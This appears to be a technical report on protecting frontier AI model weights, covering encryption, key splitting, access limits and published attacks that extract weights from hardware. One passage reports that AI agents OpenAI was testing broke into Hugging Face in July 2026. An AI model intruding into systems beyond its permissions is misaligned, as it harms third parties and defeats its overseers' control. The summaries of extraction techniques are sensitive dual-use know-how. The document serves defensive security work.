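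NIST has also begun to adapt SP 800-53 to AI. It plans a series of overlays, which are selections of controls tailored to a particular kind of system, and they will cover model weights among other components. According to *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, NIST issued a concept paper in August 2025 and an annotated outline for predictive AI in January 2026. The overlay for AI developers, the most relevant one for private weights, was still a proposal on 20 October 2026, when NIST renamed the project to follow an executive order that replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal usage. For now, a developer that wants detailed controls has to use RAND's framework or adapt SP 800-53 on its own.

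### How far to reduce the number

A developer needs few copies to avoid losing a model by accident. If each of three backups had an independent 1% chance of failing in a year, the chance of all three failing that year would be one in a million. Shared causes make it more likely that every backup fails at once, for example because one administrator can delete them all. Keeping backups in separate places under separate control reduces this risk, but it gives a thief more places to try.

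Most copies exist for capacity and speed. A developer can't shut down half its busy replicas without turning users away, and giving up in-memory checkpoints would slow its recovery from failures during training. The easier reductions are among copies that do no current work:

- old versions on servers' disks;
- test snapshots after the tests have finished;
- models on servers prepared for demand that never came;
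- a second copy in another tool's cache on the same disk.

In the example of 500 replicas, deleting each server's peer-to-peer cache after the server has loaded the model would remove 500 copies without stopping any replicas. However, new servers would have fewer peers to download from.

Research access is harder to reduce. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about how many people should be authorised to access the weights. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number falls to roughly the low tens. Others considered such a cut unnecessary, unfeasible or unjustified. The earlier formula illustrates the first group's concern. If each person had an independent 0.1% yearly chance of leaking the weights or losing their login to an attacker, the yearly chance of at least one such incident would be about 2% with 20 people and 63% with 1,000. But people differ in risk as much as copies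 do, and the formula doesn't account for what each person can do with their access.

RAND's proposal for SL3 limits how many people can have each kind of access to the weights. Up to 100 people may run their own code on the weights through a system that restricts how much data comes out. Up to 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and only 20 may make copies. Many more people can use the model through interfaces that never return its weights. For example, RAND suggests two interfaces for fine-tuning, one that runs inputs through the model and returns the final layer's results, and another that sends gradients back through the model.

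Such interfaces need careful design. RAND points out that an engineer could extract the whole model by repeatedly calling a seemingly harmless function that returns one chosen weight. Many popular tools for debugging and interpretability research give full access to the weights, so they don't meet the SL3 requirements. Researchers who depend on these tools would have to rebuild them or work on the isolated network. A strict limit therefore mainly burdens these researchers, some of whom study whether the model is safe.

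Before a developer limits direct access to the weights, it can use its access logs to estimate some of the disruption to research. If the logs show that only 30 of 400 authorised people read the weights directly in the past six months, it can withdraw direct access from the other 370 with little effect on current research.

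## Who should control stored copies and the keys that open them?

A developer has to keep some copies, so it must decide who can open them. Encryption can enforce that decision for stored copies. An encrypted file is useless without its key, a random number that is typically 256 bits long. Whoever controls the key decides who can open the copy, even if the file is on another company's drives. This control ends once a machine has decrypted the weights or someone else has received them in usable form.

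### Two layers of keys

Large storage systems generally use envelope encryption. A data key encrypts the weights, and a master key encrypts the data key. The master key stays inside a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that uses its keys internally and doesn't release them. Storing and loading a model takes seven steps:

1. The storage software generates a random data key and encrypts the weight files with it.
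2. It sends the data key to a key service, whose HSM encrypts it with the master key. Engineers call this wrapping.
3. The software saves the wrapped key beside the encrypted weights and erases the unwrapped key from its memory.
4. Later, a server that needs the model fetches both the encrypted weights and the wrapped key.
5. The server sends the wrapped key to the key service and proves its own identity.
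6. The service logs the request and checks it against a policy. If the policy allows it, the HSM unwraps the data key and the service returns it.
7. The server decrypts the weights.

An HSM suits small secrets better than terabytes. With two layers, it handles only 32 bytes, while ordinary processors encrypt and decrypt the weights.

The second layer also makes master keys easy to replace. A developer with 100 encrypted checkpoints of 14 TB each can switch to a new master key by rewrapping 100 data keys, a total of 3,200 bytes, without re-encrypting the 1,400 TB of files. Rewrapping doesn't help if a thief already has a data key. The developer then has to re-encrypt those weights with a new data key, and the thief can still open any old encrypted copy they took.

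The policy in step 6 sets out who may open each copy. It might let serving machines unwrap the key for the current 8-bit version, let test machines open a snapshot for 14 days, and require two people's approval for archived checkpoints. Staff who manage storage don't need permission to unwrap keys, and staff who manage keys don't need access to the files, so these permissions can be kept separate to prevent a stolen login from either group from giving access to both.

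This arrangement works best for a model that nobody is running. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other developers. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI later deactivated and encrypted one of the models involved, an internal prototype, and restricted researchers' access to it. No server needs the key to a deactivated model, so the model's safety depends mainly on who can lift the restriction.

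### Separate keys for separate sites

Suppose a developer keeps an encrypted copy of the same model at each of five sites. If all five use the same data key, a key leaked from any site can decrypt a file stolen from any site, so 25 combinations of leaked key and stolen file would expose the model. Giving each site its own key reduces that number to five, because each key decrypts only the file at its own site. If each site's key and file each had an independent 1% chance of leaking in a given year, separate keys would cut the yearly chance of exposing the model from 0.24% to 0.05%.

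Real leaks are less independent. An intruder who controls a server that decrypts the weights gets both the file and the key, and separate keys don't help. All five sites have the same weights, so an intruder needs to decrypt only one copy.

Separate keys limit losses more when the files differ, because someone who obtains the key to a test snapshot can't use it to open the final weights or the next model. Separate keys also let a developer cut off one site without disturbing the others, for example by refusing to unwrap a partner's key after a contract ends. The partner would still have anything it had already decrypted.

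The master keys need dividing too. If one master key wraps all five data keys, anyone with permission to use it can open all five copies. But dividing them gives staff more keys to track and more that they can lose.

### Every machine that decrypts

OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* points out that weights must be decrypted and deployed before anyone can use them, so an attacker who compromises the infrastructure that does this could steal them. In the earlier training example, 51 of the 77 copies were on disks or in object storage, where encryption could protect them. The other 26 were in host memory or HBM, where systems normally keep weights unencrypted.

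On a serving machine, it also matters which program decrypts the weights. Many servers encrypt the whole disk, and the operating system decrypts each file as programs read it. The file cache in host memory then holds decrypted weights, and any program with permission to read the file can get them. Disk encryption therefore protects against someone who steals the drive but does little against an intruder on the running server. If the serving program decrypts the weights itself, the file cache holds only the encrypted version.

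Replicas restart at all hours, so their servers need standing permission to unwrap the key. In a fleet of 500 servers, an intruder who controls any one of them can send the same request as the legitimate software, and nothing unusual will appear in the key service's log. Knowing that a developer encrypts its weights is therefore of little use without knowing how many machines can decrypt them. The developer can reduce that number, limit how often each machine can unwrap a key, and release keys only to machines whose hardware provides proof of which software they are running.

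Encryption also means that no new replica can start if the key service fails. Operators may want to save unwrapped data keys on the servers as a precaution, but that puts the key on the same disk as the encrypted file.

### Requiring two people

Dual authorization requires two people to approve each rare action that could lose the whole model, such as exporting the weights, adding a site or changing the key policy. How much this helps depends on how many people can approve. Suppose each of them has an independent 1% chance per year of turning against the company or losing their login to an attacker. The table shows the chance that an attacker gains enough approvals.

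| People who can approve | One approval needed | Two approvals needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.9% | 0.1% |
| 20 | 18% | 1.7% |
| 100 | 63% | 26% |

With 100 approvers, an attacker has a good chance of finding two to compromise. The real risk is probably higher, because approvers don't always act independently. An attacker who controls the company's login system can impersonate both approvers, and a junior employee may approve whatever a manager asks for.

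A rule requiring more than one approver fails if one person can get around it. At SL3, RAND requires at least two people to approve any update to sensitive code, and nobody should be able to avoid this by forcing a change through, editing the files directly or exploiting a known flaw. Without this protection, an engineer could alter the program that counts approvals and no longer need a second approver. At SL4, RAND adds a delay, such as 24 hours, between proposing and approving a change to the software that handles the weights. This prevents an attacker who has taken over several employees' computers from proposing and approving a change overnight.

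It makes more sense to have people approve changes to the list of machines that can load the weights automatically than to have them approve every use of a key. The Nvidia cluster described earlier averaged about 46 restarts a day, and staff who had to approve each one would soon do so out of habit.

The draft SL5 standard requires dual authorisation, but Thiergart and colleagues leave each organisation to list the actions that need it, with emphasis on those involving protected models or their keys. For any such operation on weights, at least one of the two people must be a custodian, someone with the highest of the standard's five staff clearance levels. Two authorised people must also be present at all times in the rooms that house the hardware. Everyone without custodian clearance, including suppliers' staff, needs an escort who has it.

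Thiergart and colleagues recommend the two-person rule partly because a company can't vet its staff as deeply as a government can. They leave open whether private vetting can ever be enough at SL5. They base the rule on a control from NIST, which also suggests rotating the approvers to make collusion harder and warns that waiting for a second person can be harmful when safety requires an immediate response. A developer could reasonably require two people to grant access to weights but only one to cut it off.

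The draft accepts two ways of enforcing the rule. With an approval workflow, software could open the weights at any time but does so only after two approvals. With split knowledge, nobody has the complete key, so even the software's administrators can't open the weights alone.

### Splitting a key among several holders

Threshold secret sharing is the best-known form of split knowledge. It divides a key into n shares so that any k of them can rebuild the key, but fewer than k reveal nothing about it. Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979.

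Suppose the key is the number 7 and any two of three holders should be able to rebuild it. The software picks a random slope, say 4, and uses the line

y = 7 + 4x

Alice receives the value at x = 1, which is 11. Ben receives 15, the value at x = 2, and Chloe receives 19, the value at x = 3. If Alice and Chloe meet, they can work out that the line rises by 8 over two steps, or 4 per step. Subtracting 4 from Alice's 11 gives the value at x = 0, which is the key, 7. Alice alone knows only that the line passes through 11 at x = 1. A line through that point could start at 7, 8, 500 or any other number, so her share doesn't narrow down the key.

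The software uses a parabola to require three holders, because it takes three points to determine a parabola. Higher thresholds use more complicated curves. Real systems use much larger numbers and arithmetic that wraps around at a large prime, so the size of a share reveals nothing about the key.

The choice of k and n balances the risk of theft against the risk of loss. The table assumes that each holder has a 5% yearly chance of losing their share, for example by forgetting a password or breaking a device, and a 1% chance of having it stolen. It also assumes that these events are independent.

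| Arrangement | Chance of losing the key | Chance of theft |
|---|---|---|
| One holder with the whole key | 5% | 1% |
| Three holders, each with the whole key | 0.01% | 3% |
| Both of two shares needed | 9.8% | 0.01% |
| Any two of three shares | 0.7% | 0.03% |
| Any three of five shares | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| All of five shares | 23% | Practically zero |

Giving three people the whole key protects well against loss but triples the risk of theft. Splitting the key into shares and requiring all of them protects well against theft but raises the risk of loss. If five people each hold a share and any three shares can reconstruct the key, both risks are far lower than with a single holder.

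Threshold sharing is vulnerable when the holders combine their shares, because the machine that rebuilds the key then has all of it. The key should therefore be rebuilt inside an HSM. More elaborate schemes let each holder carry out part of the decryption separately, so the complete key never exists in one place. Gathering three people is too slow for restarting a replica, so the method suits archived checkpoints and backups of master keys, which people need perhaps a few times a year.

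### Keys with no way to recover them

Most companies can restore access for an employee who loses a password or security key. At SL5, RAND rules this out for any key that protects the weights. Under its irrecoverable key policy, staff have no alternative access and no one to escalate a request to. If they lose the key, they permanently lose the data it protects.

Every recovery route is another way in for an attacker. A thief who can't break the encryption can call the help desk and pretend to be a custodian, or bribe whoever runs the recovery system. A developer can't assume that its help desk will resist attempts by the most capable states.

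Losing the key to the only copy of a model would effectively destroy the model. If the model cost $200 million to train and a single holder had a 5% chance of losing the key each year, the expected loss would be $10 million a year. Splitting the key among five holders, any three of whom could recover it, would reduce the expected loss to about $230,000 a year if each had the same independent risk of losing their share. These figures exclude the months of delay while the developer trained a replacement, which could cost a leading company more than the training itself.

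Threshold sharing seems compatible with RAND's policy if gathering the holders is the normal way to access the key, but it would break the policy if their shares were a backup for another method. A developer can also encrypt a second copy under an unrelated key with different holders. An accident would then have to affect both groups to lock the developer out, but a thief could target either group.

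A developer that loses the keys to its stored copies while the model is in service still has the weights in its accelerators. It could save them from there if its own security allows anyone to read them out. Security at SL5 should prevent this, so the developer might be able to use the model only until the last replica stops, when the weights would be lost.

### What the developers disclose

Weight security is a standard topic in developers' safety policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found it in 11 of them, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. The policies and related documents say much less about how many people are needed to open a copy.

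In 2025, Anthropic introduced a set of protections called ASL-3, meant to stop non-state attackers from stealing its weights. It listed "two-party authorization systems" among the security measures, along with limits on outgoing data and control over the software on employees' computers. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, updated in May 2026, promises that its most powerful models will have protections at least as rigorous as the existing ones. The company also says it now doubts that isolated networks, which RAND's SL5 relies on, are feasible within one to two years.

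OpenAI wrote in *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) that access to the storage for its research models' weights requires approval from more than one party. Its more recent statements are less specific. OpenAI published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) when it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the highest risk level for cyberattacks. The document promises "enhanced model weight protections and encryption" for more capable models but doesn't say who can access the weights.

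Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes several levels of security, which the company matches to the risk a model poses. It lists identity and access management as one protection against theft of the weights or unauthorised changes to them. Google can also judge a model's security adequate because it equals or exceeds that of other models with similar capabilities, but this comparison is reassuring only if those models are well protected.

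A two-party rule could cover every use of a master key or only a few administrative commands, and the approvers could number 5 or 500. Outsiders can't tell how much the rule protects unless the developer publishes the number of approvers and the types of action covered. Anthropic says it removed details from its public roadmap partly to avoid telling attackers about its current protections, but a developer could publish these two facts without helping an attacker much.

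### Copies on rented servers

Many developers run their models on cloud companies' servers. The cloud company's staff have physical access to the machines, and its software controls what runs on them. If the company also runs the key service, it has both the encrypted weights and the means to decrypt them. Encryption then protects the developer against a stolen drive or another customer of the same cloud, but much less against the company's staff or someone who has broken into its systems.

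Some cloud providers let a developer keep the master key in its own HSM outside the cloud. Each time a cloud server needs the weights, the provider's software must send a request to that HSM to unwrap the data key. The developer sees every request and can refuse it. Once the developer approves a request, however, the data key and the decrypted weights are on the provider's machine, and withdrawing the master key doesn't remove them.

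RAND's security levels are hard to meet with ordinary cloud arrangements. SL3 rules out third-party access to the weights. At SL4, RAND suspected that a cloud provider's standard service couldn't meet its isolation requirements, though a more specialised service might. The developer's hardware would need at least its own room. These rules would exclude many developers that can't afford their own data centres, and RAND gives them no alternative at those levels except a specialised service.

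Sharing a model with testers raises fewer difficulties, because most tests need only the model's answers, which testers can get over a network without a copy. Testers who need to study or alter the weights can work at the developer's site, on machines the developer controls. OpenAI says it will recommend security controls to outside partners that run its riskier evaluations.

### Two leaks by recipients

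In both leaks that RAND cited in 2024, the developer had given the weights to outsiders. In February 2023, for example, Meta released its LLaMA language models to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, someone posted the weights on the forum 4chan as a torrent, which lets people download a file from each other without a central server, and Meta had no way to recall them.

Checking each applicant doesn't help much when there are many of them, because one leak is enough. Meta's network security was irrelevant to the LLaMA leak, because the recipients had the weights legitimately. At 16 bits, the largest LLaMA model takes up 130 gigabytes. An unexpected transfer of that size out of a company's network would stand out, but it is an ordinary download for someone with permission.

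The second leak came through a customer. In January 2024, an anonymous user posted a 70-billion-parameter model called Miqu on Hugging Face, and people soon noticed that it resembled Mistral's models. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, then confirmed that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked a quantized and watermarked version of an older model. Mistral's early-access group was far smaller than Meta's, but the model still leaked, since even a trustworthy customer can have an untrustworthy employee.

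The Mistral case also shows that a developer can't treat a quantized copy as a harmless sample. A 70-billion-parameter model takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, but about 44 gigabytes at 5 bits, which is small enough to fit on a cheap USB stick. The watermark may have helped Mistral confirm where the file came from, but it couldn't bring back the copies others had downloaded.

### Customers' premises and phones

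Some customers want to run a model on their own premises because their data can't leave the building or their site has no reliable connection. The customer then has the hardware and unlimited time to examine it. If the server can start without contacting the developer, everything needed to decrypt the weights is somewhere in the machine.

For SL5, RAND proposes a sealed device, similar to an HSM, that contains the model as well as the key. The device would answer questions and allow limited fine-tuning but have no function that outputs the weights, and its enclosure would resist physical attack. RAND compared this to how the companies that vouch for websites' identities protect their most important keys. But a large model, unlike those tiny keys, needs many accelerators that exchange data at high speed.

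In 2024, RAND knew of no such device. It also left several design questions open, including whether one device should be able to copy its weights to another. Allowing this could help a developer expand its service quickly, but it would also create a way for weights to leave a device. Sealed hardware also wouldn't stop a customer from using the model's answers for distillation.

Phones are the least controlled setting, because every user receives a copy. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun et al., 2021) examined 46,753 popular Android apps from American and Chinese app stores. Among those that ran machine-learning models on the phone, 41% didn't protect the models at all. Fairly simple methods still extracted models from 66% of the protected apps that the team tested. A phone has to decrypt a model before running it, and the phone's owner can watch it do so.

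The models in that study were small and did jobs such as recognising faces or reading bank cards. Newer research suggests that the weakness remained. Ren and colleagues reported in *DeMistify* (2024) that their automated tool could locate and reuse the models in 1,250 of 1,511 popular Android apps. Phones can now run small language models too. A model with three billion parameters takes up only 1.5 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter.

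A developer can limit the damage from losing weights stored on phones by putting only a small distilled model there and testing it for dangerous abilities before release. Losing those weights would cost the developer some revenue but wouldn't expose its frontier model. Requests that need the larger model can go to the developer's servers.

### Hosting platforms

Companies often store private models on the platforms they use to share public ones. A platform with thousands of customers is an attractive target because a single break-in could expose many companies' weights. After the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with public models and didn't mention private ones. A later summary, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), said the only customer content accessed was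 five datasets.

A customer can reduce its dependence on the platform by encrypting the weights before uploading them and keeping the key. The platform then stores a file it can't open. It also can't run the model or show a preview of it, so this method suits backups and transfers better than models in daily use.

### Terms for copies in other hands

A developer that lets another organisation hold or use its model has four main ways to keep some control. They work at different times, so the developer can combine them.

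| Term | Before a leak | After a leak | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | Deters the recipient and sets security rules | Allows a claim for damages | Doesn't physically prevent copying |
| Watermark | Deters a recipient who expects to be traced | Can show whose copy leaked | Can't recall the copy |
| Master key held by the model's owner | Lets the owner see and refuse each request to decrypt | Keeps copies that are still encrypted closed | No control over decrypted weights |
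| Hardware run by the developer | The recipient gets answers, not weights | The developer can investigate its own systems | The recipient must send its data to the developer |

Contracts can require a partner to limit who has access, report incidents and delete the weights when the agreement ends. These terms work best with organisations that have money and a reputation to lose. An employee who leaks a model anonymously may never face a claim, and a court can't make the leaked weights secret again. Damages may also fall far short of the loss, because a start-up with $5 million in the bank can't compensate a developer for a $200 million model.

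A developer can trace leaks by watermarking the weights, which means giving each recipient a slightly different file. For example, the developer could choose 1,000 weights and nudge each one up or down in a secret pattern unique to that recipient. If a model leaks, the developer compares it with every pattern. The right pattern matches nearly all the nudges, while a wrong one matches about 500 by chance and rarely more than 550. Even if compression scrambled 800 of the nudges, about 600 would still match (the 200 intact ones and about half of the rest by chance), which is enough to identify the recipient.

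Two recipients who compare their files can find about half of the marked positions, because the files differ there, and can then average or alter those values to weaken the marks. A match proves whose copy leaked, but the recipient may not have leaked it, since a thief may have stolen the file from them.

Owner-held keys can protect the customer as well as the developer. A company that has paid for an adapter trained on its private data can keep the adapter's key, so the developer can load the adapter only when the company agrees. The developer keeps the key to the base model, so neither party can start the customised product alone, though a server running it has both parts in memory.

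Running the model on the developer's own hardware gives the developer the strongest control, because the recipient never has a copy to leak. This kind of access is also the easiest to withdraw, because closing an account ends it immediately. For most testers and early customers, this is better than sending the weights under a strict contract. Customers who can't send their data out would need hardware on their own premises that the developer seals and manages. A developer without such hardware should give these customers only a model whose weights it could accept being leaked.

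## Can weights be recovered from a machine's memory?

Encryption protects stored weights, but a machine has to decrypt them to run the model. Researchers have recovered weights from memory, from the connection between a computer and its GPU, and from the faint signals that chips give off as they calculate. Most of these experiments used small models on cheap or old hardware. Some methods copy weights in bulk and could work on much larger models, while others recover them one at a time.

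### Why weights stand out

An accelerator's memory also contains program code, users' conversations and intermediate results. The weights are easy to find because they fill long, unbroken stretches. An 8,192 × 8,192 matrix of 16-bit weights takes up 134 MB. Nvidia's driver generally divides GPU memory into 2 MB pages, so the matrix fills 64 of them. Serving software tends to place these pages side by side. In tests by Jain and colleagues with vLLM's default settings, 91% of the address ranges in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model mapped to adjacent physical pages, as did 96% in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model.

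The weights also stay the same while the service runs, so two captures of the memory taken an hour apart will contain different conversations but identical weights. Serving software usually loads the layers in the order the model uses them, so someone who knows the architecture, and therefore the size of each matrix, can work out where one matrix ends and the next begins.

Jain and colleagues measured how much this helps an attacker, as a baseline for testing a defence that scrambles the layout. They tried to reassemble the weights from a raw copy of a GPU's memory, without the serving software's records of where each piece was stored. They knew the model's architecture and had one correct input-output pair to check their attempts against. In about eight hours, they could rebuild up to 11 GB of weights, or 16 layers of a Llama model.

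A capable attacker with a full copy of a GPU's memory could probably look up the order of the pages instead of finding it by trial and error. In *TunneLs for Bootlegging*, Zhang, Allen and colleagues (2023) found that such a copy also contains the GPU's page tables, which record the physical location of each part of a program's data. They could extract these tables efficiently.

### What stays behind after use

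Memory chips lose their contents when the power goes off, but more slowly when they are cold. A cold boot attack uses this delay to read the memory after a restart. *DeepFreeze* (Won, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2021) tested the attack on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, connected to an Intel accelerator the size of a USB stick. The model files could be encrypted on disk, but the Pi had to decrypt them in its own memory before sending them to the accelerator.

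The attack needed physical access and less than $10 of equipment. Won and colleagues recovered the full architecture, and the weights with an error rate of 0.04% before any correction. Across six models, the recovered copies lost at most 0.5% of their accuracy.

The attack recovered 99.96% of the memory's contents at −30 °C, 99% at −20 °C and only 62% at −10 °C. Repeating it five times and taking a majority vote didn't help, because errors tended to occur in the same places. At the higher error rates found in older cold boot research, models lost up to 70% of their accuracy. Won and colleagues then repaired the damaged models using a form of distillation that didn't require the original training data, reducing the loss to under 10%.

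After Won and colleagues reported the problem in March 2021, Intel recommended secure enclaves, isolated areas inside a processor, but cheap host computers don't always have them.

A server's host memory usually sits on removable modules, so a cold boot attack could target a copy of the weights there. HBM is harder to attack because manufacturers build it into the same package as the accelerator. An attacker can't move it to another machine, so they would have to get around the original machine's start-up protections. They would also need to preserve the memory of every accelerator that holds a slice of the model.

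An error rate of 0.04% would leave 400 million wrong weights in a trillion-parameter model. Most errors might be harmless, but one wrong bit can turn 0.02 into an enormous number. Won and colleagues corrected such values by bringing them back into the normal range, and a thief could do the same with a larger model.

Data can also remain in memory while the power is on, if one program receives memory that another has used and nobody has cleared. *LeftoverLocals* (2024), by Tyler Sorensen and Heidy Khlaaf, found this problem in the local memory of many GPUs. Local memory is a small, fast area on the chip for data that a program is currently using. An attacker who could run programs on a shared GPU could read what another user's program had left there, and so recover a language model's answers.

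The attack did not recover a full set of weights. Local memory is far too small to hold a model, though fragments of weights may pass through it. An attacker who collected them would still have to work out which matrix each came from. Earlier academic work had found that data leaked between programs on Nvidia GPUs through several kinds of memory, in some cases between virtual machines.

### What systems clear, and what they save to disk

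By default, Linux fills a page of host memory with zeros just before giving it to another program, not when the previous program releases it. Old weights can therefore stay in idle memory for a long time. Ordinary programs can't read them, but an administrator or a cold boot attacker might be able to.

Whether an accelerator's memory is cleared depends on the driver and firmware. A driver that clears the main memory may still miss smaller areas such as local memory. Software libraries can also delay clearing. PyTorch, for example, keeps memory that a program no longer needs so it can be reused quickly. That memory stays allocated, so the driver doesn't clear it.

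An operator can test its own machines by having one program fill the memory with a recognisable marker and another look for it afterwards. *LeftoverLocals* used this method. A driver update may change the result, so the operator should repeat the test after each one. A developer that rents accelerators should ask the provider which memory it clears between customers, and when.

The operating system can also write memory to disk, where the weights survive without the errors of a cold boot attack. It does so in three common situations:

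- **Core dumps.** After a crash, Linux by default saves the data that a program created or copied into its own memory, but leaves out files that the program only mapped into memory. Whether the dump contains weights depends on how the program loaded them.
- **Swap.** When host memory runs short, the system moves rarely used data to disk. It can simply drop a cached copy of a weight file, but weights that a program has converted or copied may go to swap. Many programs lock the memory that they use for transfers to accelerators, which keeps it out of swap.
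- **Hibernation.** A computer saves its memory to disk before switching off. Servers rarely hibernate, but laptops often do, so a researcher's laptop may save a small model this way.

On machines that handle private weights, operators can encrypt the disks, turn off swap and hibernation, and send core dumps to storage with the same protection as the weights.

### Reading weights on their way to the GPU

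When a server loads a model, the weights usually travel from host memory to the GPU over PCIe, the standard connection between a computer's processor and its add-on hardware. In *Hermes Attack*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2020) rebuilt complete models by recording this traffic, which was unencrypted. They considered a company that sells its model inside a device, such as a surveillance system, to a customer who wants to copy it. The customer could copy the model even if the device's software had no flaws.

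Zhu and colleagues needed physical access, a commercial device for recording PCIe traffic, and earlier recordings of models they knew. They tested three image-recognition networks on three consumer GPUs. Only 1% to 2% of the recorded packets were useful, but each reconstruction took 5 to 17 minutes. On 10,000 test images, the copies were exactly as accurate as the originals.

The attack copies the weights rather than estimating them, so a larger model mainly means more data to record. If a server splits a 1 TB model across eight accelerators, each connection carries 125 GB. At the peak loading speed of 6 GB per second that Jain and colleagues observed, each 125 GB slice takes about 21 seconds to load. The attacker would have to record all eight connections, or capture different slices during different restarts.

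Once the weights are in HBM, they don't cross the connection again until the server reloads them. Replicas in the Nvidia cluster described earlier restarted about every three days on average, so an attacker with a recorder in place wouldn't have to wait long. Reinforcement learning creates even more opportunities to record weights because it involves repeatedly sending new ones to the machines that generate samples.

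Evidence on large models is limited. Jain and colleagues lacked the special hardware for the attack, so they simulated it in software, using a small image classifier. Recent datacentre GPUs can encrypt the connection, which would stop an eavesdropper.

### Copying the GPU's memory directly

An attacker who controls the GPU's driver doesn't need to wait for a restart. Zhang and colleagues modified Nvidia's driver to copy a GPU's entire memory to a file, as a tool for studying how GPUs manage memory. The tool runs on the machine that contains the GPU and requires administrator control of it. This makes it less alarming than Jain and colleagues' description of the paper, which says it shows that an uninvolved machine can read HBM at high speed.

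An attacker who does have that control can copy the weights quickly. Jain and colleagues report that extracting 48 GB took about 45 seconds. At that rate per accelerator, copying a 1 TB model from eight accelerators in parallel would take about two minutes. Running a model uses little of the PCIe connection's capacity, so users might not notice a slowdown.

Recent research suggests that an attacker may sometimes gain this access without administrator rights. In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses some memory cells so often that bits in neighbouring cells flip. According to The Hacker News (2026), researchers at the University of Toronto showed in July 2025 that Rowhammer works on Nvidia GPUs with GDDR6 memory. Their attack, GPUHammer, could reduce a model's accuracy by up to 80% but didn't reveal its weights.

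GPUBreach, which followed in April 2026, is more serious. According to CyberInsider's *New GPUBreach attack achieves root access via memory corruption*, the attack changes bits in the page tables, which lets a program read and write memory across the GPU, and this could include another program's weights. Google paid the researchers a bug bounty, and Nvidia said it might update its existing advice on Rowhammer. Both attacks used GDDR6, but the accelerators that run the largest models generally use HBM, so the results may not apply to them.

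### Leaks through shared processors

Some flaws let a program learn about others on the same machine without full access to their memory. *CacheOut* (van Schaik, Minkin and colleagues, 2020) exploited a flaw in Intel processors that exposed data from the small caches inside a processor core. An ordinary program could steal the weights of a small neural network running on the same core. The attack could even read data from an idle enclave in SGX, Intel's enclave technology.

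CacheOut leaked at most 2.85 kibibytes per second, so leaking 1 TB would take about 11 years. Intel scheduled a fix for June 2020, and updated machines no longer have this flaw.

A slow leak threatens a large model's encryption key more than the weights themselves, and an attacker who steals the key can still expose the model. At its peak rate, CacheOut could in theory leak a 32-byte key in about a hundredth of a second. Finding the key would take longer, but van Schaik and colleagues recovered encryption keys from other programs.

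GPUs have similar problems. Nvidia's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) feature divides one datacentre GPU into partitions so that several customers can share it. Zhang and colleagues found that the partitions still shared a cache that speeds up memory access. Programs in separate partitions could use the cache to send each other hidden signals at up to 31 kilobits per second, with about 99.8% accuracy. The attack worked on a commercial cloud service.

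This kind of leak, called a covert channel, requires a malicious program on the victim's side that can already read the weights. Sending 1 TB through it would take about eight years. Zhang and colleagues reported the flaw to Nvidia in October 2022. Nvidia opened an investigation, but the researchers had heard nothing further when they published.

Other leaks reveal a neighbour's activity rather than its data. Zhang and colleagues could tell which of six machine-learning frameworks was running in another partition. *NVBleed* (2025) found that timing on NVLink, Nvidia's connection between GPUs, can leak information. More recently, *Behind Bars*, by Gu, Levine and colleagues, described an attack on how MIG divides another cache. Customers who share a GPU can expect researchers to find more such flaws, though these usually reveal a trace of the model, not a copy.

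### Measuring power and electromagnetic signals

A chip's power use and electromagnetic signals vary slightly with the numbers it processes. Suppose it multiplies a secret weight by many known inputs. For each possible value of the weight, an observer can predict how the signal should change from one input to the next. The value whose predictions fit the recorded signals best is probably the right one. Each recording, called a trace, is noisy, so the observer needs many.

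Fillo, Mikulec and colleagues (2026), in *Guess My Weight*, used this idea to recover all 32 bits of one weight in a neural network. The network had only 67 weights and ran on a simple microcontroller at 7.37 MHz. The attack succeeded 99% of the time with 171 traces and every time with 263 or more.

The conditions were favourable to the attack. Fillo and colleagues chose the inputs and attacked the first multiplication in the network. They had also recorded 50,000 traces with known weights on the same board, so the attack may work less well on a different board of the same type.

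GPUs perform many calculations at once, which makes each one harder to isolate. In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) held an electromagnetic probe near two Nvidia Jetson boards, small computers for products such as cameras and drones. They knew the architecture of the image-recognition network running on the boards and could practise on identical hardware.

On the older board, they recovered 9,564 parameters from the network's first two layers, using up to 20 million traces that took ten days to record. On the newer one, they recovered 316 parameters from the first layer, using up to 3 million traces. Once the traces were ready, recovering each weight took five or six minutes of computing.

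Horvath and colleagues recovered well under 1% of the network's millions of parameters. They judged a full extraction beyond their own computing resources but within reach of a well-funded company or state. Nvidia acknowledged the findings and advised users to prevent physical access.

### From small devices to datacentres

The table compares the main results with what an attacker would face when trying to steal a trillion-parameter model from a datacentre.

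| Result | Access needed | What the researchers recovered | Obstacle with a trillion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Won and colleagues | Physical, with a restart | Six models, with 0.04% weight error | Preserving the memory of every accelerator |
| *LeftoverLocals* | A program on the same GPU | A language model's answers, not a set of weights | Only fragments pass through local memory |
| Zhu and colleagues | Physical, during loading | Three image models, with no loss of accuracy | Recording every connection; encryption |
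| Jain and colleagues, memory copy | Control of the driver, with the method they used | 11 GB of a language model, checked against a known output | Getting control of the driver on enough servers |
| van Schaik and colleagues | A program on the same processor core | Weights of a small network | About 11 years per terabyte |
| Horvath and colleagues | A probe beside the chip | 9,564 parameters | Millions of years of computing on one GPU |
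| Fillo and colleagues | Power measurements | One weight, exactly | Separating one calculation from many others |

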